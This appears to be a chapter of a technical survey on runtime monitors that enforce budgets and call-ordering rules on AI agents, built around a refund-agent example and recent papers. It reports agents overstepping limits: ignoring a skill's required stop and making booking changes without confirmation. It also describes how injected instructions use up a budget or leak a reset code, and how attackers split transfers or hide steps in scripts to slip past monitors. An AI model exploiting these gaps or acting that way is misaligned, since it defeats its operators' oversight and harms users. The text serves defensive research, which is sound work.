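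Hints and registries both depend on someone's description of a tool. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the labels from the tool's code instead. In their example, a tool writes a file, as its description states, but also reports the file's size to a metrics service. A program that analyses the code finds both effects without running the tool. This approach needs access to the code and a way to verify that the server runs the same code. Because the analysis has to cover every possible input, it can show that a tool writes files but not which file a given call will write. Adam and colleagues therefore put a small sandbox around each effect inside the tool, which checks the actual file path when the call runs.

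### Where the monitor sits

Where the monitor intercepts a call also affects what it can recognise. At the tool call, it receives the request in its most meaningful form, with a named operation, an order number and an amount, but it gets no information about what the tool then does. If the agent calls a tool that runs a Python script, the call contains the script's name or text, and predicting every effect from that is generally impossible. In Adam and colleagues' example, the metrics report never appears as a tool call.

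A network proxy receives requests from every program on the machine whose traffic passes through it, including the Python script. It can record each request's destination, but most web traffic is encrypted, and the proxy must decrypt it to record the method and contents. Even then, it needs an adapter for the particular payment service to recognise a POST as a $90 refund. It also misses changes that stay on the machine, such as deleted files.

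The operating system is the lowest of the three positions, and programs have to go through it to open a file or a network connection. *Tether*, a Google DeepMind paper (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), describes a monitor at this level for agents that run shell commands. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and traces its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests. From the trace, Tether infers a sequence of simple actions, such as copying a file or uploading it to a particular host, and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. File changes can wait until the command ends, but a forwarded request can't be recalled, so Tether has to decide on each request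 before forwarding it, while the command is still running.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and uploads the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload and refuses the second. It labels each file with a level of secrecy and passes the label on whenever data moves from one file to another, so the report becomes sensitive when the agent copies the inventory into it. When the trace doesn't show whether data moved, Tether assumes it did. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file gets the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing.

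Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, an approval system based on a language model, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers also gave Auto Mode Tether's policy, it wrongly stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught fewer of the attacks (89.2%).

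The phrase "within its scope" covers only runs in which every action ran in the foreground, left a trace and had a meaning that Tether models. Between a fifth and a third of the runs on each benchmark depended on the content the agent wrote, such as malicious code in a file it was allowed to edit, and Sistla and colleagues accept that no formal monitor can handle these. Tether also does not model what happens inside a database, it stops tracing background processes when the main command ends, and it decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services in the tests. A stricter policy can block background processes and database connections outright, though some legitimate tasks need them. The false-alarm rate is probably an underestimate, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces.

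Tether would not help much with the refund agent's daily limit. None of its 11 kinds of action includes a payment or an amount, so a refund would appear only as data sent to the payment service's address. However, an operating-system monitor can use that address to block every connection to the payment service that does not come from the refund tool. A monitor at the tool call can then count the refunds. The shop needs both monitors if its agent can run shell commands.

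### Complete mediation in practice

Complete mediation depends on a few conditions that someone has to check for each deployment. The most basic is that the agent has no second way to reach the service. Brooker's gateway meets this condition for network traffic. The payment service's password also has to stay with the monitor or the tool, because an agent that can read it can pay through any program that reaches the network.

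A general-purpose tool such as a shell, a browser or a database connection can produce almost any effect, so the operator has to confine it, supply an adapter that recognises its effects, or remove it. The monitor also has to track delayed effects. A call that schedules a job changes nothing in the payment records today, but the job may make a payment tomorrow. Santos-Grueiro's CXI treats text in a similar way. It lets an agent copy untrusted text into a comment, but if another program later acts on the comment, the text counts as untrusted again and that program's actions need their own check.

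The labels and adapters have to match the current version of each tool. If a payment service changed its `amount` field from dollars to cents, a monitor with the old definition would record a $90 refund as $9,000 and refuse it, and someone would notice the refusal. If the field changed from cents to dollars, the monitor would record a $9,000 refund as $90. ClosureBound records the version of the effect's definition and requires a new authorization when that version changes.

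Finally, the monitor and the service must parse each call the same way. Otherwise, the monitor may approve one action while the service carries out another, and every later rule will rely on a false record. The risk is greater when a request states the same fact twice. In Composio's example, the tool's name appears both in the body and in a header, where a proxy can read it easily. A monitor that reads only the header needs some assurance that the server will reject a request if the two names differ.

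As one remedy, the monitor can discard the original text and send the service a new request built from the record it checked. Zhu and Wang require the trusted adapter or the receiving service to translate the actual request again and proceed only if the result has the same digest as the record that ClosureBound approved. Many outside services do not offer this check. If the adapter cannot perform it either, Zhu and Wang claim only that the monitor authorized the request it sent, not that the conditions it checked still held when the service acted.

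## Limiting how many calls are made and how much they add up to

A budget is a trace rule that caps the number of calls or the total of one argument across calls. It can limit the refund agent to $250 a day, which a field rule cannot do. The monitor needs to store only two numbers to enforce the simplest kind of budget.

### The count and the sum

Let $n$ be the number of refunds the monitor has allowed so far and $s$ their sum. Both start at zero. The operator sets a maximum number $N$ and a maximum sum $B$ (how to choose them is a separate problem). When the agent proposes a refund of amount $a$, the monitor allows it only if

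$$n + 1 \le N \quad \text{and} \quad s + a \le B$$

If it allows the refund, it adds 1 to $n$ and $a$ to $s$. If it refuses, both numbers stay as they were.

Suppose the shop allows each customer five refunds and $250 a day:

| Proposed refund | Count so far | Sum so far | New sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 41, $90 | 0 | $0 | $90 | allow |
| Order 42, $90 | 1 | $90 | $180 | allow |
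| Order 43, $90 | 2 | $180 | $270 | refuse |
| Order 44, $60 | 2 | $180 | $240 | allow |

Refusing the refund on order 43 uses up nothing, so the smaller refund on order 44 still fits.

The sum can never exceed the limit, because the monitor only changes it to a value within the limit. This guarantee requires a field rule that accepts only positive amounts, since a refund of −$90 would lower the sum and make room for more refunds. The monitor must also be able to read the amount. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor whose permissions can limit amounts, and a request with an unreadable amount never satisfies a permission with such a limit.

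A cap on the sum still works when an agent splits a payment, since ten refunds of $25 count the same as one refund of $250. A cap on the count suits actions that have no amount, such as emails and deletions. But one call can have many effects, such as an email to forty people. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) therefore count effects instead of calls in *Agenra*, their language and monitor for such limits. An email with two recipients counts as two units, even if both addresses are the same.

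### What counts as a day

The simplest daily limit resets both numbers at midnight. Suppose the agent pays two $90 refunds at 23:50 and two more at 00:10. Each day's total is $180, so all four pass, and the customer receives $360 in twenty minutes. Because a 24-hour period can overlap two calendar days, this limit allows up to twice the intended sum within 24 hours.

A sliding window fixes this. The monitor stores the time $t_i$ and amount $a_i$ of every refund it allows. At time $t$, it adds up only those from the preceding period of length $W$, and allows a new refund of amount $a$ if

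$$a + \sum_{i \,:\, t - W < t_i \le t} a_i \le B$$

At 00:10, refunds in the preceding 24 hours total $180, so the monitor refuses another $90, which would bring the total to $270. It can allow a $90 refund again at 23:50 the next evening, when the first two refunds drop out of the window. No 24-hour period can now exceed the limit, because when the monitor allowed the last refund in that period, the sum it checked included all the others. The monitor has to store a list of refunds instead of two numbers, but the cap on the count keeps that list short.

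An agent can still take $250 every day, which comes to $7,500 in 30 days. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) note in *The Irreversibility Budget* that short windows limit bursts, while slow campaigns need long ones. In one of that paper's simulations, an attacker spread its spending over three windows, and budgets that reset in each window let 72% of the campaign through. A single fixed cap over the whole period either blocked ordinary work as well or made no difference. A shop can require each refund to pass both a daily and a monthly limit, but the monthly limit has to leave room for a busy month.

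### Two calls at the same moment

Suppose the customer has received $180 and two agents each propose a $60 refund. The monitor handles the requests in parallel. For each one, it reads a sum of $180, computes $240 and allows the refund, so the customer has now received $300 in total.

Peng and Wu's stale authorization had a similar result, but there an application supplied an outdated total. Here the monitor keeps the total itself, and the error occurs because another request can read it between the test and the update. The monitor therefore has to do both in one indivisible step. The second request then starts from $240, reaches $300 and fails the test.

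This is easy to overlook because a proof about a monitor can assume that the problem doesn't occur. Shivakumar and colleagues, for example, prove their results for calls that arrive one at a time, so a system with parallel agents has to queue its calls before those proofs apply.

### Reserving before the call and settling afterwards

Designers also have to choose whether the monitor updates the total before or after each payment. If it updates afterwards, other refunds can pass the check in the meantime, and a crash between the payment and the update leaves that payment out of the total permanently. If it updates beforehand, the total includes payments that then fail.

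Reservation deals with both. The monitor keeps a third number, $r$, for money it has set aside for calls still in progress, and allows a refund only if

$$s + r + a \le B$$

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds reservations into a runtime, the layer of software through which agents reach files, programs and remote services. Its preliminary check rejects a call that would exceed the limit, but doesn't set aside room under the limit for a call that fits. Two calls can therefore both pass the check when there is room for only one, and only the reservation prevents them from using the same room.

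Before sending the call, the runtime records its intention and reserves the largest amount the call might use. It writes both to durable storage in a single transaction, so they survive a crash. Just before dispatch it checks again that the permission is still valid. Afterwards it settles the reservation according to what it has learned. For a reserved refund of $90, the four cases look like this:

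| What the monitor learns | Change in $r$ | Change in $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| The service paid $90 | −90 | +90 |
| The service paid $70, after deducting a fee | −90 | +70 |
| The call certainly never went out | −90 | 0 |
| Nothing, because of a timeout or a crash | −90 | +90 |

The last row matters most. Under Zhang's rule, a missing reply, a timeout or a dead process is never evidence that the service did nothing. Agent libOS charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement, and it does not automatically repeat the call when it restarts. If the payment did fail, the shop can spend $90 less until the window moves on or somebody checks with the payment service. The error can cause a false denial, but it cannot push the real total over the limit.

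Agent libOS applies this procedure to model and tool calls, bytes, tokens and running time. It doesn't budget money, though the accounting would be the same for refunds. In Zhang's tests, the runtime completed all 33 tasks with no unauthorized effects and no false denials. Those tests cover the entire runtime, so they are weak evidence of how well the reservations work under heavy parallel use.

AGATE and Agenra charge the budget once, just before the call goes out, and never refund it. This is safe and needs no settlement, but failed calls to an unreliable service can use up the limit. If an Agenra policy allows one email and the mail server rejects the first attempt, the agent cannot try again.

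An agent can reserve room it never uses and so shut out other agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose letting stale reservations expire. That is reasonable for calls the monitor has not yet sent, but if a call has been sent and not answered, releasing its reservation would mean assuming the call failed, which is the mistake that Agent libOS avoids.

### Whose calls share a budget

The monitor needs a rule for which calls count toward the same total. The shop's limit is per customer. If the monitor kept a separate total for each session, a customer could open three chats and collect $750. If it kept one for each agent, the effective limit would rise every time the shop started another copy of the agent. The shop may also want a total across all customers, in case one injected message reaches many conversations.

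AGATE limits calls through grants, which are permissions that run out. An operator's grant names the permitted tools and can set a target, an expiry time, a number of uses, a maximum amount per call and a maximum total. When a human approves a request, AGATE creates a grant for that exact request. By default, the grant lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. The monitor first looks for a grant that covers the call, then runs its other checks, and counts the call against the grant only if it passes them all.

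Each grant has its own total, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these limits don't cap the combined total of grants issued separately. If the refund agent holds three $100 grants, it can pay $300, and every grant's record will be correct. They also list exhausted grants, retries and split requests as still to be tested, so the paper offers a working design for these limits but no evidence of how they perform.

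The same problem arises when one agent starts others. If each helper begins with a fresh budget, the first agent can get around its own limit by starting more helpers. Agent libOS counts every call against the process that made it and every process above it. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) instead requires the budgets an agent hands out to stay within its own, with limits on tokens, API calls and cost. As an example of what these limits are meant to prevent, the paper cites a report of two agents that asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

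Dividing a budget among agents in advance can leave part of it unused. If a $250 refund limit is split equally between two agents and the first has paid the customer $90, it cannot pay another $60, even though the total would be only $150. A shared total avoids this, but all the agents then depend on one record.

A call can also count against several totals at once. The procedure that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose reserves room in all of them together:

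```
reserve(amount, accounts):
  in one indivisible step:
    for each account in accounts:
      if account.spent + account.reserved + amount > account.limit:
        refuse
    for each account in accounts:
      account.reserved = account.reserved + amount
    return a reservation number
```

For a refund, the accounts could be the customer's and the shop's. The procedure checks every account before it changes any, so if the refund would exceed the shop's limit, no reservation is left on the customer's account.

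Overlapping permissions cause a different problem, because a call that matches several of them uses up only one. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent may delete B once under a first permission and A once under a second. The monitor counts each call against the first matching permission that has a use left. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover A as well. If the agent then deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B. It can also delete A twice, which nobody intended.

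A better rule for choosing which permission to count a call against cannot always prevent this. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and each can be used once. When the agent calls A, the monitor has to count the call against one of them without knowing whether B or C comes next. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this result to Barth and Mitchell, who found it for digital-rights licences. Agenra includes a checker that looks for such losses before a changed policy takes effect. On 51 changes that Agenra's developers wrote themselves, the checker approved all 21 that kept existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. Operators who do not need permissions to overlap can avoid the problem by keeping them separate.

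### A budget for a whole fleet

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler test a shared budget on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of potential loss in a trading day. On a normal day the agents stay within that limit. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying sensible for all of them at once.

For each order, the budget in this design charges an estimate of the loss that would remain after cancellations and refunds, rather than the full price. The estimate is set high enough to cover the actual loss in 95% of cases. In the simulation the charge is 52% of the order's value, so a $50,000 order uses $26,000 of the budget. Nine such orders fit ($234,000), but a tenth does not ($260,000). A trusted service sets the charge, because a hijacked agent could otherwise describe a final payment as refundable. A refund that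 the shop can't recover would count in full.

With only a cap on each order and a rate limit on each agent, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. The excess grew with the size of the fleet, and while 10 agents stayed within the tolerance, 200 reached 9.7 times the tolerance and 1,000 reached 48 times. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the tolerance.

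The last result follows almost directly from the design, since a monitor that refuses every charge above the limit cannot record more than the limit. The comparison with other defences is more informative. In one test, attackers split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the individual caps. Those caps let the full amount through, while the shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the attackers divided the transfer. With a circuit breaker, which stops the fleet once observed losses reach the limit, losses ended slightly above the limit when they were reported instantly and at 2.2 times the limit when the reports came late.

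The budget also blocked legitimate work. It allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders in the burst, and once the burst had used up the day's budget, routine orders failed too. With a smaller budget for each workflow under the company's limit, a well-behaved workflow completed 89% of its work when another misbehaved, up from 48%. A human authority could also approve 50 further actions per window from a separate, audited allowance, which left the ordinary limit unchanged.

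The loss estimates are the weakest part. When they were half what they should have been, 32% of runs exceeded the tolerance without any warning. When they were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed spending went through, which operators would at least notice. Estimates that are correct on average can also fail. If the event that makes all the agents buy also makes their orders harder to cancel, the estimates are all too low at once. In such runs, 59% exceeded the tolerance.

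Agents seem to act alike when they read the same thing. In recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that, on average, 84% of the agents that met the same planted instruction made the same kind of external change, even though they were working on different tasks. This supports setting a limit above the level of the individual agent. How much such a limit would help a real company is unknown, because the purchasing results come entirely from a simulation whose prices and recovery rates the researchers chose.

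### Who spends the budget first

A budget limits the number of calls but does not reserve them for the user's task. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) formalizes this with two small examples and proves the results in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

In these examples, a trusted planner uses the user's request to fix the agent's plan of calls before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. Once the agent has read such text, the model may insert an extra call at any point. Dongol compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys injected text. The agent counts as secure if injections let an attacker tell apart only secrets that the attacker could also tell apart through the reference agent. Disclosures that would result from following the plan anyway therefore don't count against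 the agent.

In the first example, Budget Race, Alice's agent reads her calendar and a private reset code. It then reads an email and, if the email asks for a meeting, replies with the calendar. The monitor allows one `Send` call. The attacker's email asks for a meeting and also tells the agent to include the reset code. The model follows this instruction before the agent reaches its planned reply, so the injected call sends the code and uses up the budget. The monitor then blocks the planned reply. Dongol proves that the agent sends at most one message, as the budget requires, but still leaks a secret that the reference agent never sends.

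The second example, Budget First, reverses the order. The plan sends the calendar, then reads the email and shows it to Alice. Sending the calendar uses the budget's only unit, so the monitor refuses every injected `Send` call, whatever its contents. The proof covers every way the model might turn an email into `Send` calls and every schedule, fixed in advance, on which it might obey them.

The protection works because the plan uses up the message budget. If the limit were two messages, the attacker could use the second. The limit must also cover every tool that can carry a secret out, and Dongol notes that an injected request to the inbox would still leak a secret if it contained one. Many tasks cannot be done in this order. For example, an agent asked to "refund the person who sent me money last week" must read the transactions before it can pay.

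Dongol's theorems also leave out much of what this kind of monitor has to handle. They concern information leaks, so they don't apply to a harmful payment that reveals nothing. They also exclude models that choose every call as they go, as most of the agents described so far do. The result for Budget Race depends little on those assumptions, because a single bad order of calls is enough to defeat the budget, and an agent that chooses its calls freely can produce that order too. The positive result for Budget First is harder to extend beyond those assumptions.

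### Rules that belong beside a budget

A budget should be combined with other checks. In Budget Race, a field rule that limited replies to the calendar would have stopped the reset code. Human approval works in a similar way if the person approves the exact message, because an injected call then passes only if it sends the same text. If the person approves only the tool, the approval acts as a budget of one call, which an injected call can use up first. Dongol proves that when people approve exact messages, exactly the approved replies are sent, provided that the injections ask only for `Send` calls and the model does not keep following them forever. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

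For the refund agent, the account rule ensures that money goes only to the customer, and the return rule limits refunds to returned goods that have arrived. An injected instruction can still change which eligible order the agent refunds first, leaving too little of the refund limit for the intended order. It can also cause the agent to refund the same order twice unless the monitor has a rule against repeats.

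Shivakumar and colleagues give a more complicated case. An agent has to read a private report, remove its private fields, look up Alice's address and send her the result, and it may do each step only once. The policy lets only public data leave, requires the address to come from a particular directory, and requires the body of the email to come from the step that removes private fields. These rules stop the agent from sending the raw report or writing to someone else. But an attacker can have the agent run the removal step on some other text, and because that step can't run again, the report can no longer be sent. Requiring the removal step's input to come from the private report blocked this attack and still allowed all six legitimate orders of the steps.

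If an attacker uses up the budget first, the limit's usefulness depends on the harm. A spending limit still helps, because a hijacked agent with $250 left can lose at most $250. But a limit on messages does little to protect a reset code, since a single message is enough to leak it.

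## Limiting the order of calls

An ordering rule permits a call only after, or only before, certain other calls. The shop needs one because a budget of $250 a day does not stop the refund agent from paying $90 for goods the customer still has at home. The rule could require the agent to verify the customer's identity, then confirm that the warehouse has received the return, and only then pay the refund.

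### The rule as a finite automaton

A finite automaton is a fixed set of states with a table that gives the next state for each event. For order 41, the monitor starts in state 0 and follows this table:

| State | `verify_identity` returns true | `get_return(41)` returns "received" | Agent proposes `refund(41, ...)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing established | go to 1 | stay | refuse |
| 1: identity verified | stay | go to 2 | refuse |
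| 2: return received | stay | stay | allow |

Any other call or result leaves the state as it is. The monitor changes state only after a tool has returned, because a failed check must not count. In this trace the refund goes through:

```
verify_identity("C-204")  -> true           0 to 1
get_return(41)            -> "received"     1 to 2
refund(41, 90, "C-204")                     allowed in 2
```

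In this one it does not:

```
verify_identity("C-204")  -> true           0 to 1
get_return(41)            -> "in transit"   stays in 1
refund(41, 90, "C-204")                     refused in 1
```

The agent in the refused trace called the right tools in the right order, so a rule that checked only tool names would have allowed the payment. After the refusal the automaton is still in state 1, and once the parcel arrives the agent only has to repeat the lookup. The automaton never leaves state 2, so this rule would also permit a second refund for order 41.

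In this table, a return lookup made before the identity check doesn't count, so the agent has to repeat it. If the shop accepts the two checks in either order, the table needs a fourth state, for a received return without a verified identity. In general, $n$ checks in a fixed order need $n+1$ states, while $n$ checks in any order need $2^n$, one for each set of checks the agent might have completed.

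### The same rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Its past-time form refers only to events that have already happened, which suits a monitor because the trace then contains everything it needs for a verdict. The refund rule becomes

$$\Box\big(\text{refund}(x) \Rightarrow \Diamond^-(\text{received}(x) \land \Diamond^-\,\text{verified})\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
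|---|---|
| $\Box$ | at every step of the trace |
| $\text{refund}(x)$ | at this step the agent refunds order $x$ |
| $\Rightarrow$ | if the left side is true, the right side must be true as well |
| $\Diamond^-$ | at some earlier step |
| $\text{received}(x)$ | `get_return(x)` returned "received" |
| $\land$ | and |
| $\text{verified}$ | `verify_identity` returned true |

Before the agent refunds an order, it must verify the customer and then confirm that the same order was returned. The checks must happen in this sequence because the brackets put one $\Diamond^-$ term inside the other. If the two terms were side by side, the agent could do the checks in either sequence.

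The monitor can keep one bit for each $\Diamond^-$ instead of searching the whole trace at every refund. A bit $V$ becomes 1 when the identity check succeeds, and a bit $R_x$ becomes 1 when order $x$ comes back and $V$ is already 1. The monitor allows a refund of $x$ only if $R_x = 1$. Since $R_x$ can't be 1 while $V$ is 0, the two bits have three possible combinations, which are the automaton's three states.

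Temporal logic is one of several notations for such rules. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) match temporal logic to ordering rules, regular expressions to resources that an agent must release before reacquiring, session types to single-use confirmation codes, and logics with counting to budgets. They think the choice should depend more on the algorithms available for checking rules written in a notation than on what the notation can express.

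### One state per order

If the monitor kept a single automaton for all orders, the return of order 41 would move the automaton to state 2, and the agent could then refund order 42 even though order 42 was never returned. The monitor therefore needs a separate state for each order number. The formula expresses this with the variable $x$, because the rule must hold separately for every value of $x$.

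With $k$ orders and three states each, there are up to $3^k$ combinations, so writing them out as one automaton is impractical. A table with one row per order is enough. An order without a row is in its starting state, so the table grows with the number of returns the agent has confirmed, not the shop's total number of orders. Each row takes nine bytes, eight for the order number and one for the state, so a million rows need about 9 MB plus the table's overhead.

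The rows take little memory at this scale, but a long-running monitor still has to delete old ones at some point. This is safe for an "only after" rule, because an order whose row is gone goes back to its starting state, and at worst the agent has to check the return again. Deletion is unsafe for budgets and rules against repetition, because a monitor that has lost the record of a payment will permit another one.

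### Sapien's policy language

A temporal formula like the one above forbids certain calls and leaves all others alone. A Sapien policy instead describes whole sequences of calls, and the monitor refuses any call that cannot continue one of them. Tiffany and colleagues build the policies, which a language model writes for each request, from regular expressions:

```
a . b      a, then b
a + b      a or b
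a*         a any number of times, or not at all
a || b     both, with their steps interleaved in any way
a@x        a, with its arguments and result stored as x
```

The stored values are what "refund the person who sent me money last week" needs. A policy for that request could look like this:

```
list_transactions@t .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me), amount=PREDICATE(was_paid))
```

Here `paid_me` and `was_paid` are short Python functions. The first returns true if the proposed recipient appears as a sender in last week's entries of `t`, and the second checks the amount in the same way. The dot means the agent must read the list first, and because `send_money` appears once without a star, the agent can pay only once.

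The policy is slightly too loose if several people paid the user last week. As Tiffany and colleagues define the language, each function receives only its own argument, so if Alice sent $20 and Bob sent $500, a payment of $500 to Alice would pass both checks.

A variable stored inside a repetition becomes a list. The monitor can therefore let an agent read any number of emails and then forward one, provided that email is on the list of those read and comes from Acme.

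Interleaving is for requests with independent parts. Two tasks of two steps each can be interleaved in six ways, and two of three steps each in 20, so writing out every order with `+` soon becomes impractical. The notation is short, but the automaton is larger because, for two tasks, each state pairs a position in one with a position in the other. Ten independent two-step tasks would need at least $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states.

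### Tracking several possible positions

A monitor can't always determine which part of a policy a call belongs to. Tiffany and colleagues describe an agent that has to forward Acme's invoice to accounting and reply to a question from Bob. Each task starts with an inbox search, and the policy leaves the search words open because the agent might phrase them in many ways. When the agent searches for "Bob", the automaton can therefore match the search to either task.

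Sapien keeps both possibilities. Each is a pair of a state and the values stored on the way to it. In the table, `invoice` and `question` are the variables that hold the search result for each task:

| Call | Possibilities afterwards |
|---|---|
| `search_emails("Bob")`, with result B | `invoice` = B; or `question` = B |
| `search_emails("Acme")`, with result A | `invoice` = B, `question` = A; or `invoice` = A, `question` = B |
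| `forward_email(9)` | `invoice` = A, `question` = B |
| `reply_email(7)` | `invoice` = A, `question` = B |

The third call involves email 9, an Acme invoice from result A, so it passes the check only if `invoice` holds A. The monitor therefore drops the other possibility and checks the reply against B alone. A monitor that had immediately assigned the first search to the invoice task would have refused a correct call.

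The monitor allows a call if at least one possibility permits it. An agent cannot combine parts of two possibilities, because each one must account for the whole trace. The number of possibilities can grow quickly. If five tasks all start with the same open search, there are 120 ways to assign five searches to them. In tests with policies for ordinary requests, checks that did not involve a language model took less than a millisecond per call.

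### What "earlier" means with several agents

All of these rules treat the trace as a single sequence. When several agents work in parallel, an approval can precede a call in the log but be unrelated to it. Suppose a manager approves a refund in one agent's conversation, and a second agent that never received the approval then pays a different refund. A rule that only requires some earlier approval would allow the payment.

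Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, order events in a graph instead of a single line. An event counts as earlier than a call only if the same agent produced it before the call, or if it reached that agent through a message or a tool result. Their system, FORGE, can then require that the events that may have influenced the call include an approval. It cannot establish that the approval did influence the call, since an agent may receive a message and ignore it.

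The log can also be ambiguous. Barke and Murali describe an agent that acquires a resource, hands the work to a helper and releases the resource. In the trace, the release can come before or after the helper's work, depending on how the monitor translates the run into events, and only one of these orders satisfies the rule.

### Checking a call during generation

Sapien waits for a complete call before it decides. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, move the check into the process by which the model writes the call. In their system, Agent-C, the return condition would look roughly like this:

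```
Before(refund(order = x), True,
       r: get_return(order = y), y == x && output(r) == "received")
```

Every refund needs an earlier lookup of the same order with the right result. `True` means the rule covers all refunds. `After` requires a later call instead, and `Seq` requires two calls in a given order. Conditions can also read the service's database.

A second `Before` rule could require an identity check before each return lookup, but it would block every lookup for an unverified customer, even lookups that never lead to a refund. Kamath and colleagues warn that chained `Before` rules are stricter than the sequence they seem to describe.

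After the model writes a call's tool name and arguments, Agent-C uses an SMT solver to check whether the trace with this call added could still continue in a way that satisfies all the rules. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the text back to the tool's name and has the model write something else, with a penalty on the choice that failed. This requires the probabilities of the model's possible next tokens (the small pieces of text it writes), which companies that run closed models do not provide in full. For those models, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again, which uses more tokens. Agent-C also discards the call if the solver reaches no answer.

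Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace could satisfy the rules before Agent-C returned a call, it still can afterwards. The proof assumes that no other process changes the services' data, so it doesn't cover the stale authorization that Peng and Wu describe.

Agent-C raised the share of rule-abiding behaviour on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both models from 2025. The 100% follows from Agent-C's design. The increase in completed tasks is more interesting, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. However, this comparison favours the agent with the monitor, because tasks completed by breaking a rule did not count as successes.

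A formal rule can differ from the sentence it came from. In one of their examples, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The printed condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so a separate check must confirm that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

### Turning each decision into a solver query

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, also use a solver, but ask it about the calls so far and the one the agent now proposes, and not about possible continuations. They developed VIGIL for agents that load skills, and it first translates each call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and part of the output. A rule $\text{prec}(\psi, \psi')$ then means that an event matching $\psi$ may happen only after one matching $\psi'$. VIGIL expands it over the trace:

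$$\bigwedge_{e}\Big(\psi(e) \Rightarrow \bigvee_{e' \prec e} \psi'(e')\Big)$$

The large $\bigwedge$ uses "and" to join the conditions, one for each event $e$, and the large $\bigvee$ uses "or" to join the candidates among the earlier events $e'$. In the trace with the refused refund, the condition on the refund requires the first or second event to be a confirmed return of order 41. Neither is, so the recorded facts contradict the rule. The solver also returns a smallest set of conditions that produces the contradiction, which shows that the refund is the call to block.

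A rule can use a shared variable to require that two events involve the same value. Li and colleagues take their main example from a recorded run of a driving-video task, in which the agent estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to mark moving objects. The agent validated only the finished result, but the rules also required it to validate the estimate before using it. With the shared variable, only a validation of that same estimate satisfies the rule.

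The trace is complete and finite, so an ordinary loop over the events would give the same result. The solver mostly provides a uniform way to handle different rules and find the offending call. It is more useful in Agent-C, which has to reason about calls that have not been made yet.

On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL flagged 69 of 72 violations and 8 of 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec, a monitor that judges each proposed action in isolation, flagged 34 of the violations and 12 harmless runs. VIGIL's misses came from steps hidden inside scripts. Its false alarms came from errors in translating the written rules, such as dropping the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes. Checking a trace took 0.27 seconds on average, and translating the rules with a language model took another four seconds.

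Li and colleagues also ran published skills with stand-ins for the outside programs. In one run, which involved no attacker, the instructions for a Databricks tool required the agent to stop if the tool's version was too old. The version check did not return an acceptable result, but the agent carried on with its commands.

### Offering only the permitted tools

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) prevents most forbidden calls by showing the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. A developer marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to, and the library looks up the current state before each turn to choose which tools to list. For example, a refund agent starts with only `verify_identity`. After a successful check, it can propose a refund, which a person then approves or rejects. If the model names a tool that is not on the list, the library rejects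 the call before it runs.

When the developer defines the agent, Concordat also checks that every state can lead to a final one. This catches a process with no exit, but it assumes that the tools can return any of their listed results. In the refund automaton, state 1 would pass this check even if the customer never posts the parcel, because a confirmed return leads onward.

Withholding applies to whole tools. Once order 41 is ready for a refund, the refund tool has to be on the list, and the model can then also call it for order 42, even if that order isn't ready. A shop with many orders would still need a check on the order number.

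Sikaroudi tested the idea on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, where the agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. The simulated customers pushed back when first asked, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". The standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 task runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1, a much older model. With Concordat there were no unconfirmed changes, and task success did not differ significantly. In the first Haiku run, the benchmark gave full marks to eight of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the booking ended up as the customer wanted.

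The result of zero is less impressive than it looks, as Sikaroudi acknowledges, because the measurement and the gate use the same check for a "yes". That check looks for a keyword, so it would accept "yes, but not that one". The test protocol also keeps the writing tools available until the customer's next message, so one "yes" could cover several changes in a row.

### What a monitor can enforce

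An agent can break some rules without making any single call where the monitor should have intervened. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's actions and stop the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) summarise the answer as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

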